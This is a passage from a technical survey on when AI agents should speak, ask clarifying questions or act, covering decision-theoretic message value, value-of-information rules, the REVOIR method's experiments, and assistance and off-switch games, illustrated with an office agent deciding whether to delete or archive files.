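Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee report that the value of the acknowledgement is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, and the other figures follow from their payoff table. When $p$ is 0.3, robot 1 should go high whether or not it acknowledges. The acknowledgement only creates a 30% chance that robot 2 goes high too, in which case robot 1 gets 2 instead of an average of 3.

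### Why a true message can do harm

The acknowledgement is true, costs nothing to send and passes between robots on a joint mission, yet robot 1 does better to keep quiet. This looks odd beside a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility. If an agent can see an observation $o$ before it chooses an action $a$ with payoff $u(a)$, then

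$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid o] \;\ge\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

The left side is the value the agent expects if it looks before choosing, and the right side is the value it expects if it chooses now. Looking can't make things worse on average, because the agent can ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway.

That argument holds only if the agent's options and their payoffs stay the same. They do when the agent merely learns something. But when the agent sends a message, the hearer may act differently, and this may change the payoff of the action the agent would have taken anyway. For example, Robot 1 can still go high after acknowledging, but another robot may now be on the lookout point.

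An interruption usually gives the agent information and also influences the teacher. When the office agent asks whether "clear" meant archive, it learns from the teacher's answer, but the question also changes what she thinks and what she says next. The theorem about free information covers only what the agent learns from the answer, so it isn't enough to decide whether the agent should interrupt, even if there were no downside to taking up her attention.

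To judge what a message to its teacher is worth, an agent has to consider what she would have said if it had kept quiet. Suppose the agent truthfully says that it knows how to do the export. The teacher understands the message correctly and skips the rest of her explanation, in which she would have mentioned that finance wants a different file format this month.

Even so, being able to speak doesn't hurt an agent that calculates correctly, because it can always choose silence. The danger comes from rules such as "always confirm receipt", which remove that choice. In *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents*, Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and Wehe (1991) had already pointed out that a message can lower the sender's expected utility as well as raise it.

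It also helps the sender to know whether the message arrived. If robot 1 could see whether its acknowledgement got through, it would go low when the message arrived and high when it didn't, and its expected value would be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6. The same unreliable acknowledgement would then be worth +0.6 instead of −0.3. An agent that leaves a note in a chat window should therefore check for a sign that the teacher has read it before acting as if she has.

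### From the robots to the three repairs

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee put a value on two messages that each resemble one half of an uncertainty report.

The first resembles "I'm clear on the export." Suppose robot 2 can see the high lookout and knows that robot 1 doubts this. If robot 2 says nothing, it expects robot 1 to go high, and it gets 4. If it says, "I know what is behind the trees," robot 1 goes low, robot 2 goes high, and robot 2 gets 5. The statement is worth 1 to robot 2, entirely because it changes what robot 1 does. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee remark that one agent may often be wrong about what another knows.

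Telling the teacher "I'm not sure what you want me to do with the files" works only if the teacher responds. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's robots each maximize their own payoff, so a robot has no reason to answer just because another wants information. Durfee, Gmytrasiewicz and Rosenschein showed in *The Utility of Embedded Communications* that answering can still increase the robot's own payoff.

In their example, only a single tree stands in the way, so robot 1 is 99% sure that robot 2 can see the high lookout. Sending a message now costs 0.1. Robot 1 expects 4.96 from going low, and mentioning the lookout would raise this to 5, a gain of 0.04 that doesn't cover the cost. Then robot 2 asks whether there are any lookouts beyond the tree. Robot 1 infers that robot 2 can't see the high one and will stay put, and its own expected payoff falls to 2. Mentioning the lookout would still bring it up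 to 5, so the message is now worth 3, or 2.9 after the cost, and robot 1 answers purely in its own interest. (Asking was worth 0.3 to robot 2, by its own estimate.)

In the 2001 version, robot 2 says, "I cannot see through the tree," instead of asking a question, and robot 1 gives the same reply. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee conclude that a question between selfish agents works as a declaration of ignorance.

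The office worker is in robot 1's position. She heard "OK", so as far as she knows, explaining "clear" again would waste her time. The agent only has to tell her that it hasn't understood. It doesn't have to persuade her to help, because she wants the folder dealt with properly.

Durfee and colleagues add that if there were no second lookout, robot 1 would stay silent to save 0.1, so robot 2 could take the silence as a "no". An agent should be more cautious about a teacher's silence, because she may not have noticed the question.

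The case in the 2001 paper closest to the agent's correction involves a disguise. Robot 2 can now see both lookouts, and it may have solar panels that it could recharge at the low one. Robot 1 is camouflaged as a bush and thinks there is a 50% chance that robot 2 mistakes it for one and expects it to stay where it is. Robot 1 could correct this mistake by saying, "I am not a bush," which is worth 0.5, but saying that it will observe from the low lookout is worth 2.

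The correction is worth less than the announcement because it leaves robot 2 to guess where robot 1 will go. An agent therefore has reason to include its plan when it corrects a teacher. If she has seen the agent open the delete menu, "I'm planning to archive them" is more useful to her than "I wasn't deleting them", which leaves her wondering what the agent was doing.

None of these messages closely resembles a confirmation question. The robots can fail to receive a message, but Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee left out misunderstandings for simplicity. Any message a robot receives is therefore understood as the sender meant it, whereas "clear" in the office can be received and still misunderstood.

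### Do people choose the same messages?

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee compared their calculation with the choices of 32 graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering. In each of four scenarios, two anti-missile batteries faced missiles A and B. The students picked the best and second-best of six options for what battery 1 should tell battery 2: that it would shoot A, that it would shoot B, what interceptors it had, the location and warhead size of A, the location and warhead size of B, or nothing.

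| Main thing battery 1 was unsure of | Best message by the calculation | Utility | Students who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What battery 2 expected battery 1 to do | "I'll shoot down A" | 7.31 | 24 (75%) |
| Whether battery 2 had detected missile B | The position and warhead size of B | 3.64 | 22 (69%) |
| Whether battery 2 had short-range interceptors | "I'll shoot down B" | 2.63 | 27 (84%) |
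| Very little; the right targets were already clear | No message had any value | 0 | No clear favourite |

Random choice among six options would have produced about 17% agreement, so the students' choices of which message to send largely matched the calculation. Their choices of when to send none matched it less well. In the last scenario, most students seemed indifferent between speaking and staying silent, with a slight preference for sending useless messages. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that the students had trouble seeing that a normally sensible message was useless there, and that people may also talk to maintain a social bond. An agent that learned when to speak by copying people might also learn to send useless messages.

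Some messages have negative value even though they are sure to arrive. In the scenario where battery 1 should announce that it will shoot A, announcing B instead has a utility of −1.26. Battery 2 would respond by aiming at A, the missile with the larger warhead, which is better left to battery 1.

A second experiment tested whether the calculated values of messages matched the actual benefit of communicating. Two batteries faced seven missiles and could send one message before each of three salvos. In one episode that Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee describe, the utilities of the three messages added up to 92.03, and expected damage was 91.8 lower than without communication. In another, the utilities added up to 246.57 and the reduction was 356.4, so the calculation underestimated the benefit by nearly a third. When both batteries were fully working, communication cut average damage from 717 to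 652 for pairs of software agents and from 800 to 710 for pairs of students.

These results support the calculation, but they come from a setting that suits it. The students received a written description of what was known and uncertain, the list of possible messages was short, and both batteries had the same goal of shooting down the same missiles. A teacher doesn't give the agent such a description of herself, and the agent has to come up with its own messages.

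### When the agent looks only one message ahead

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's calculation is *myopic*, meaning it counts only the immediate effects of a single message. In *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009) studied what goes wrong when agents decide as if now were their only chance to communicate. Their agents share a goal but work on separate parts of it. When either agent starts an exchange, both reveal their whole situation, and the team's reward drops by a fixed amount.

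An agent that reasons this way talks too much, partly because it assumes that the other agent will never speak first. In Becker and colleagues' illustration, Alice goes to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. If Bob ignores the possibility that Alice could call him, he should keep calling her to find out whether her car has broken down or the shop has run out. In real life he doesn't, because he knows that she would have called if something had gone wrong, so her silence is evidence that nothing has.

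In their numerical version, one rover collects a sample that is equally likely to be type A or type B. A second rover plans to collect type A, and the team earns a bonus of 10 if the samples match. If the first rover finds B, telling the second is worth 10 minus the cost of communicating. The second rover doesn't know what the first has found, so it values an exchange at half of 10, or 5, minus the cost. If communicating costs less than 5, the second rover therefore calls every time, even though the first would have called if it had found B.

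Surprisingly, a larger deduction for communicating can therefore improve the team's score. The team can earn at most 12 points before deductions, including two for other samples. When each exchange deducts 4.5 points, the rovers always communicate and the team nets 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. When each exchange deducts 5 points, the second rover stops calling and the first calls only when it finds B, so the team nets 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 9.5 on average.

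Two agents that each have a good reason to speak can do worse together than if neither ever spoke. In another of Becker and colleagues' examples, each agent considers speaking in a certain situation. One calculates that this is worth 2 points, and the other calculates that it is worth 1. Both figures include the same 4-point benefit, which arises when the two situations occur together. The team can collect that benefit only once, so the two policies together are worth 2 + 1 − 4 = −1.

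An agent can make the same mistake in a teaching session if its model leaves out that the teacher can also speak up. It will then ask about things she was about to explain or would have mentioned if they mattered. It can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into her silence. Bob can rely on Alice's silence because she knows what would count as a problem, but the office worker doesn't know that "clear" caused one, so the agent can infer very little from her silence.

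Myopic agents also speak too early. They send a message if it has a positive value now, even when it would be worth more later. To fix this, Becker and colleagues have the agent compare speaking now with waiting one step and then speaking only if it is still worthwhile. The agent speaks now only if doing so gains more than waiting. In one example, this halved the expected number of exchanges, from 1 to 0.5, without reducing the reward.

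Suppose, using invented numbers for the folder example, that settling what "clear" means is worth 5 points, asking a question loses 1 point, and there is a 50% chance that the teacher's next sentence will settle the meaning. If the agent asks now, it nets 4 points. If it waits and asks only if it still needs to, it asks half the time and nets 4.5 points on average. Waiting is better as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

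Becker and colleagues combined the two remedies and tested them on a rover problem and on a problem with two satellites that could get extra reward by scanning the same place at the same time. On the satellite problem, the combined method consistently beat the myopic one, except when communication carried no penalty or a penalty so large that communicating was never useful. In the worst case, the combined method's running time grows exponentially with the number of steps the agents look ahead.

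Even when it looks ahead to the final step, the method doesn't guarantee the best plan, because the agents choose their physical actions assuming they won't communicate again. Such an agent would avoid any task worth starting only if it could ask for help halfway through. The method also requires that neither agent's actions affect what the other observes, which is rarely true when a teacher watches an agent work.

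### Planning messages and actions together

A later extension of the I-POMDP, the *communicative I-POMDP*, plans actions and messages together. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019) outlined it in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, and Gmytrasiewicz (2020) fully developed it in *How to Do Things with Words*. At each step, the agent chooses both a physical action and a message, which can be empty. The receiver treats the message as one more observation.

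The agent finds the best pair with a *Bellman equation*, which defines how good a belief is in terms of how good the beliefs that may follow it are. In slightly simplified notation:

$$U(b) = \max_{(m,a)} \Big\{ R(b,m,a) + \gamma \sum_{(m',o)} \Pr(m',o \mid b,a)\; U(b') \Big\}$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, including its beliefs about the other agent's beliefs. $R(b,m,a)$ is the immediate reward it expects from sending message $m$ and taking action $a$, minus any penalty for sending the message. The sum runs over the messages $m'$ and observations $o$ that might come next, each of which leads to a new belief $b'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

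The value of staying silent includes the value of being able to speak later, because $U(b')$ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose well at the next step. An empty message also counts as evidence in the belief update, so an agent in Bob's position could learn from Alice not having called. The model therefore handles both problems that Becker and colleagues identified, at least in principle.

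Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the value of messages with a version of the tiger game in which two players share the rewards, and each hears the growl from the correct side only 60% of the time. A player who listens alone needs seven growls in a row from the left to become 94% sure that the tiger is there, which happens at step 8. In the example with messages, the players also tell each other how likely they think it is that the tiger is on the left, and the player reaches 94% at step 5, after four growls and three messages.

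When its partner reports a 60% belief after one growl, the player works out that the partner must have heard the tiger on the left, and treats the report as one extra growl rather than adopting the 60% as its own belief. It also keeps track of which parts of the partner's later beliefs came from its own messages, so that it doesn't count the same growl twice. The example follows one favourable sequence, in which all the growls and reports agree, so it doesn't show how much the players gain from communicating on average. It also assumes that the players are honest, although the model lets an agent doubt what it hears.

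In this model, a message is a probability distribution over anything the agent has beliefs about, including the other agent's beliefs and future actions. Uncertainty reports and corrections about the agent's plans fit this format fairly well. For example, the office agent could send "97% sure of the export steps, 60% archive and 40% delete". But Gmytrasiewicz leaves questions and statements about the past to future work, so the model doesn't cover an ordinary confirmation question or a statement like "I was asking about the old invoices".

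Both papers also assume for simplicity that every message arrives, so an acknowledgement of receipt would be worthless because the sender would already know that its message had arrived. Gmytrasiewicz notes that an agent with an unreliable channel would also need probabilities for what the other party sent given what arrived, and for what the other party received given what the agent sent. An agent that might misread "clear", and whose teacher might misread its reply, would need similar probabilities.

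Adding messages can't make an I-POMDP easier to solve. An agent that considers up to $M$ models of the other party, nested $l$ levels deep, has to solve about $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or 100 for ten models and two levels. Durfee and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty with long dialogues, where the number of possible exchanges soon becomes too large to search. They proposed that an agent should store exchanges that had worked well, such as a question followed by an answer, and reuse them in similar situations, even if a new search might find something slightly better.

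## Asking, acting, or acting and being corrected

A question to the teacher is useful mainly for its answer, so the agent can calculate the question's value by comparing what it would do with the answer to what it would do without it. That value depends on the agent's alternatives to asking. It could act on its best guess without expecting correction, or act and rely on the teacher to object if the guess was wrong.

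### The value of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for agents built on language models, using a concept that decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. The agent has a belief $b$ about the teacher's intent $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ is how good action $a$ would be if her intent were $\theta$. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

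$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

Suppose it first asks question $q$ and receives answer $y$. Its belief changes to $b_y$, and a different action may now be best. The *value of information* of the question is the average of what the agent can expect after the answer, minus what it can expect by acting now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y \Pr(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The agent should ask a question if the question's value exceeds $c$, the cost of asking. If several questions qualify, it should pick the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most.

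In the office, suppose the agent has learned that the teacher usually deletes files when she clears a folder, so it now puts 80% on deleting and 20% on archiving. Doing what she meant is worth 10. Archiving files that she wanted deleted is worth 4, because the folder is at least empty. Deleting files that she wanted archived is worth −90. (These figures are also invented.)

| What the agent does | She meant delete (80%) | She meant archive (20%) | Expected utility |
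|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −90 | −10 |
| Archive | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 10 − $c$ | 10 − $c$ | 10 − $c$ |

If the agent can't ask, it should archive the files, even though the teacher probably meant delete. Deleting would be right four times out of five, but the loss from one wrong deletion would far outweigh the gains from four right ones. With these figures, deleting without asking is the better choice only if the agent is more than 94% sure she meant delete.

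A reliable answer would raise the agent's expected utility from 5.2 to 10, so the value of information is 4.8. This value is lower if the answer might be wrong. The agent should ask if asking would reduce its utility by less than the value of the information.

People weigh some of the same things when deciding whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models a listener who is more likely to ask when *expected regret* is higher. Expected regret is how much worse the listener would do, on average, by taking the action that looks best now than by acting with full information. In the folder example, expected regret is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. This equals the value of a reliable answer, as it always does when an answer would remove all the uncertainty.

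In their first experiment, 125 participants chose replies for people who had been asked a question, such as a bartender asked what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only one sort of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When the list was long, participants asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's taste. When it was short, they tended to list everything, and being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked.

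The second experiment fits the formula less well. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 120 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to ask or to act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Adding a second possible cabinet, or the equivalent in other scenarios, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and a third possibility added nothing. More serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about 4.5 points, whereas in the formula the value of asking grows in proportion to the loss from a mistake. Participants only imagined these mistakes, so they may not have felt the full stakes, but an agent that copied their ratings would respond too weakly to the difference between a mistake about a cabinet and one about a year's invoices.

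### Acting first and letting the teacher object

The table assumes that a wrong archive stays as it is. The teacher may instead notice the files and tell the agent to delete them. This is a *teacher's correction*, in which she puts right something that the agent has already done or said. Suppose she is certain to notice, and correcting the agent costs $k$ in attention and delay. Archiving then yields

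$$0.2\times 10+0.8\times(10-k)=10-0.8k$$

Asking yields $10-c$, so it is better than archiving only if $c$ is less than $0.8k$. If $c$ and $k$ are equal, the agent should archive first, because a question always takes her attention, while she has to make a correction only four times out of five. Asking is more attractive when $k$ is large. If she discovers the archive a week later and has to work out what happened, $k$ might be 5. Archiving would then yield 6, and asking with $c = 1$ would yield 9.

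The agent also needs to know how likely she is to notice a mistake. If she notices with probability $q$, archiving yields $5.2+0.8q(6-k)$. With an easy correction ($k=1$) and an even chance that she notices, this is 7.2, so the agent should ask if asking reduces the payoff by less than 2.8. If she were certain to notice, the limit would be 0.8. The agent can make her more likely to notice by saying "I've archived the files", which needs no reply if she is happy with the result.

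None of this works for a permanent deletion, because the teacher's protest doesn't bring the invoices back. The outcome is still worth −90, minus the effort of protesting.

An undo function can make it right to follow the likelier reading. Suppose the software keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the teacher is certain to notice a mistaken deletion within that time and reverse it, which lowers the payoff by $k$. Deleting, the likelier reading, then has an expected payoff of $10-0.2k$, which beats archiving at $10-0.8k$. A question is worth asking only if it lowers the payoff by less than $0.2k$. A designer may save the teacher more interruptions by adding an undo function than by improving the agent's questions.

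### Why information gain is a poor guide

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty, whether or not it changes any decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two possibilities ranges from 0 bits when one is certain to 1 bit when they are equally likely. A reliable answer about the folder removes all the entropy, so its information gain equals the entropy the agent had before asking.

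| Chance that she meant delete | Best action without asking | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Archive | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 80% | Archive | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| 94% | Archive | 0.33 | 5.6 |
| 99% | Delete | 0.08 | 1.0 |

As the chance that she meant "delete" rises from 50% to 94%, her answer removes less uncertainty but becomes more valuable, because without it the agent can't safely delete the files and keeps archiving ones she is increasingly likely to want deleted. An agent that asked only when it was less than 90% sure would stay silent at 94%, near the point where asking is most valuable.

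Information gain can also favour questions whose answers don't affect the agent's choice. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would teach the agent something about her, but wouldn't help it choose between the flights. Asking when she has to arrive could settle the choice.

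In their early robot experiments, Woodward and Wood rewarded only certainty. An office agent with that objective would be neither rewarded for sorting out the folder nor penalized for ruining it. Deleting the files and watching whether the teacher protested would reveal her intent about as well as asking, so the agent would have no reason to ask instead. A task reward distinguishes asking from deleting because it depends on what happens to the invoices. Woodward and Wood wondered how to measure success if the aim were to please the human.

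Huang and colleagues compared predicted value and information gain as guides for choosing questions. They trained an agent by having it try questions on simulated users, and varied how it chose them. Choosing by predicted value gave higher average scores than choosing by information gain in all six settings. In two customer-service settings, choosing by information gain scored 3.3 and 2.0 percentage points lower than using no guidance. The researchers suggest that the agent may have used turns it needed for the task to ask informative questions.

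The same work exposes a gap in the standard formula, which assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of an answer. A language model might ignore or misapply the answer, in which case asking can do harm even if it takes no time or effort. Huang and colleagues therefore measured a question's value by running the same agent from the same point in a conversation, with and without the question, and comparing the results. The agent could ask its own questions in both cases, so the difference was what the extra question added.

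Robotics offers some evidence both for and against choosing questions by information gain. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) reports that its own method outperformed information gain in a synthetic environment, an assistive-robot environment and a language-processing problem. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), however, information gain produced easier questions and faster learning in simulations and a user study. Earlier methods picked the question whose answer the robot was least able to predict, which could mean asking a person to choose between options she could barely tell apart. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that comes from her difficulty in answering, so it favours questions she finds easy.

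Information gain is easiest to defend when an agent is learning what a person likes, as Bıyık and colleagues' robot was. An agent that doesn't yet know which decisions it will face can't tell which facts will matter, so it is reasonable for it to reduce its uncertainty in general. The office agent knows that it is about to clear a folder, so it can judge which facts matter for that decision.

*CLAIM* (2026), a method for language models, picks the clarifying question with the highest information gain about the answers that several models would give, not about the user's intent. A question that leaves those answers unchanged therefore scores zero. This partly accounts for a question's effect on decisions, but the score ignores how much harm a wrong answer would do.

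### How REVOIR decides

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, presented REVOIR, a method that lets a language model compare asking with acting and, where possible, with acting and being corrected. It needs no additional training. In its version for answering questions, it works like this:

1. *Propose intents.* A language model reads the conversation and lists five things that the user might mean. It then rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights that add up to one, which serve as the agent's belief.
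2. *Estimate the value of acting.* The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent, and REVOIR takes the weighted average. If the user can make corrections, REVOIR also simulates a correction for each intent and adds the expected value of a second attempt.
3. *Estimate the value of asking.* The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intent would reply, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. REVOIR averages the scores and subtracts the cost of the exchange.
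4. *Choose.* REVOIR asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting. After the user replies, it starts again from the first step.

Messages longer than a set word limit incur a penalty, which rises steadily with length and reaches 1 at twice the limit. Answers score between 0 and 1, so the designer can make the agent ask less by lowering the limit.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe "value of information" as an improvement in their introduction, but in their equations they use it for the whole expected value after the answer. For the folder, it is 10 in the sense their equations use and 4.8 in Dong and colleagues' sense. Both lead to the same decision, because 10 − $c$ exceeds 5.2 exactly when 4.8 exceeds $c$, but a reader who compares figures from the two papers could easily be misled.

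REVOIR simplifies by assuming that the chance of a correction is one minus the weight of the most likely intent. This makes sense if the agent always acts on the most likely reading, as it usually would when answering a question. In the folder example, the agent archives because that is safer, and there is an 80% chance that the teacher will correct it, but REVOIR would estimate 20%. If corrections took little effort, REVOIR would therefore undervalue archiving, and the agent might ask when it should have gone ahead.

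### Ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. One question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. A language model played the user and knew which meaning was intended. A second model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one setup the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could reject the answer and explain the intended meaning.

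Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR and a variant that maximizes information gain on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using seven different word limits for each.

| Method | Questions, when the answer is final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, when the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, best-scoring limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
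| Information gain, lowest limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, best-scoring limit | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Generic reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Answer after seeing the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the information-gain variant by replacing the task reward with the logarithm of the agent's belief in the user's intent. The expected reward is then the negative entropy, as in Woodward and Wood's experiments. At its higher word limits, this variant asked as many as nine questions per conversation. The extra questions made it more certain, but its answers were no better than with five.

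The differences in correctness are small. Even an agent that has seen the right answer scores only 0.619, because it loses points when it puts the answer in its own words. At its best, REVOIR closes a little under half the gap between answering at once and that ceiling when its answer is final, and about 60% of the gap when the user can correct it. One alternative did better when the answer was final, scoring 0.564. It ran the generic reasoning agent 20 times, took a majority vote on whether to ask and picked the best result, but it processed about 74,000 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation, more than three times as many as REVOIR. REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods based on entropy asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar correctness.

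When REVOIR could be corrected, its behaviour changed in the way the folder calculation suggests. At six of the seven word limits, the total number of questions and corrections was lower than the number of questions it had asked when its answer was final. At the lowest limit, the total rose slightly. The information-gain variant needed more exchanges at every limit because its calculation leaves out the chance that a wrong answer will be corrected.

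The generic agent reasons in writing before each step and decides for itself whether to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it sought very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers infer that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than checking whether the model had understood the question.

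Another strategy, found by accident, is to cover every likely meaning in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering without asking anything first and using more than minimal reasoning, beat every method that asked questions. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. Such answers did well because the scoring didn't penalize length. Hedging like this gives the user more to read. It is often possible when an agent answers questions, but not when it has to choose between deleting files and keeping them.

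### Household preferences

The second test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for someone whose preferences it can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences the agent has satisfied by the end. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard this as a handicap because the other methods could ask at any point.

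| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Generic reasoning agent | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | nearly 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Agent that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

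REVOIR with examples satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The examples were the full preference lists of the familiar users, so when REVOIR was tested on a familiar user, that user's list was among them. The comparison on new users is fairer, and REVOIR still led by 13 points there.

These results depended on how REVOIR represented its uncertainty as well as on its decision rule. The version that produced them kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule but kept probabilities for complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as the generic agent. REVOIR stopped asking questions because it expected the next one to make almost no difference to the meal. The penalty for asking had little effect, since Nguyen-Hien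 and colleagues set it at only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1.

### What the simulations leave out

Language models played the users in both tests. To check the first test, human annotators read logged conversations and judged whether they would have been satisfied if they had asked the original question. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the other ten rejections, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real people might not correct mistakes like these, and an agent that acts first and waits for a correction would then treat their silence as approval.

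Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a simulated user who brushed off one clarifying question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR didn't account for this behaviour, but still gave the most correct answers when its answer was final.

A second limit is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the teacher wants the invoices deleted only if the audit has finished and the finance team has its own copies, and the agent thinks each of these is 80% likely. If it asks about the audit and the answer is "yes", the chance that deleting is right rises from 64% to 80%, which is still too low for it to delete the files. It would archive them whether the answer was "yes" or "no", so the question appears to have no value. The same is true of asking about the copies first, so the agent asks neither question.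 Yet the two answers together would let it delete safely 64% of the time and gain 6 each time, for an average gain of 3.84. Asking about both in one message would solve the problem here, if the agent considered that question.

### An earlier test with fixed questions

Dong and colleagues tested their rule eight months before REVOIR appeared, in a more controlled setting. The agent chose from a predefined set of questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, and each question cost a fixed amount. The conversation ended as soon as the agent acted, so the user had no chance to correct it. There were four tasks:

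- guessing an animal from 100 possibilities, with a reward of 1;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, with a reward of 10;
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given her last five choices;
- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details from the request.

The researchers combined the first two tasks to see whether the agent would adapt to the stakes. Their agent kept asking for several more rounds when the reward for a correct diagnosis was 10, unlike an agent that stops at a fixed level of confidence.

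By their count, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the agent reached a certain level of confidence, and Dong and colleagues tuned these separately for each condition. The value-of-information rule needed no tuning. Its scores on the combined task with Gemini 2.5 Flash show where it failed:

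| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule's largest lead in this table is 1.36, at a cost of 0.05. At the two highest costs the rule lost, and in the last row it did worse than an agent that never asked. With correct probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, because the rule recommends a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. The rule is therefore least reliable when the cost is high,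 because a small overestimate is then enough to make it recommend a question that isn't worth asking.

### Assistance games

REVOIR treats a conversation as an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a two-player game in which a human and a robot always receive the same reward, determined by a parameter that only the human can observe. To earn a high reward, the robot therefore has to find out what the human wants, so nobody has to program a separate rule that tells it to care about her answer.

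Until recently, researchers could solve only small games of this kind. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier studies, including the fruit-collecting experiments by Woodward and colleagues, had about ten possible goals or fewer. Its own environment has around $10^{400}$ possible goals.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief in such a game depends both on what the person does and on her whole *policy*, meaning what she would have done in every other case. If the teacher always says "archive" when she wants files archived, then "clear" almost certainly means delete. But if she uses "clear" for both, the agent can't tell from the word which one she wants.

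Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simplify the game by assuming in advance how the user behaves, which turns it into a POMDP. The agent's beliefs then cover what the user wants but not what she thinks the agent has understood. REVOIR can therefore decide when to ask a clarifying question, but it cannot discover that a teacher is explaining something it already knows.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a simple assistance game to work out when a robot gains by consulting a person. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. In the office, suppose the agent can either delete the files, which is worth 10 with 80% probability and −90 with 20%, or leave the folder alone, which is worth 0. Deleting without permission has an expected utility of −10. If the agent proposes the deletion and the teacher blocks it whenever it would be a mistake,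 the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 0 for leaving the folder alone, the agent's best option without consulting her.

That gain depends on the agent being uncertain about what the teacher wants and the teacher being at least somewhat rational. Suppose the teacher errs with probability $e$, whether by blocking a deletion she wanted or by approving one she didn't. The expected utility of consulting her falls to $8-26e$, so the agent still gains if she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

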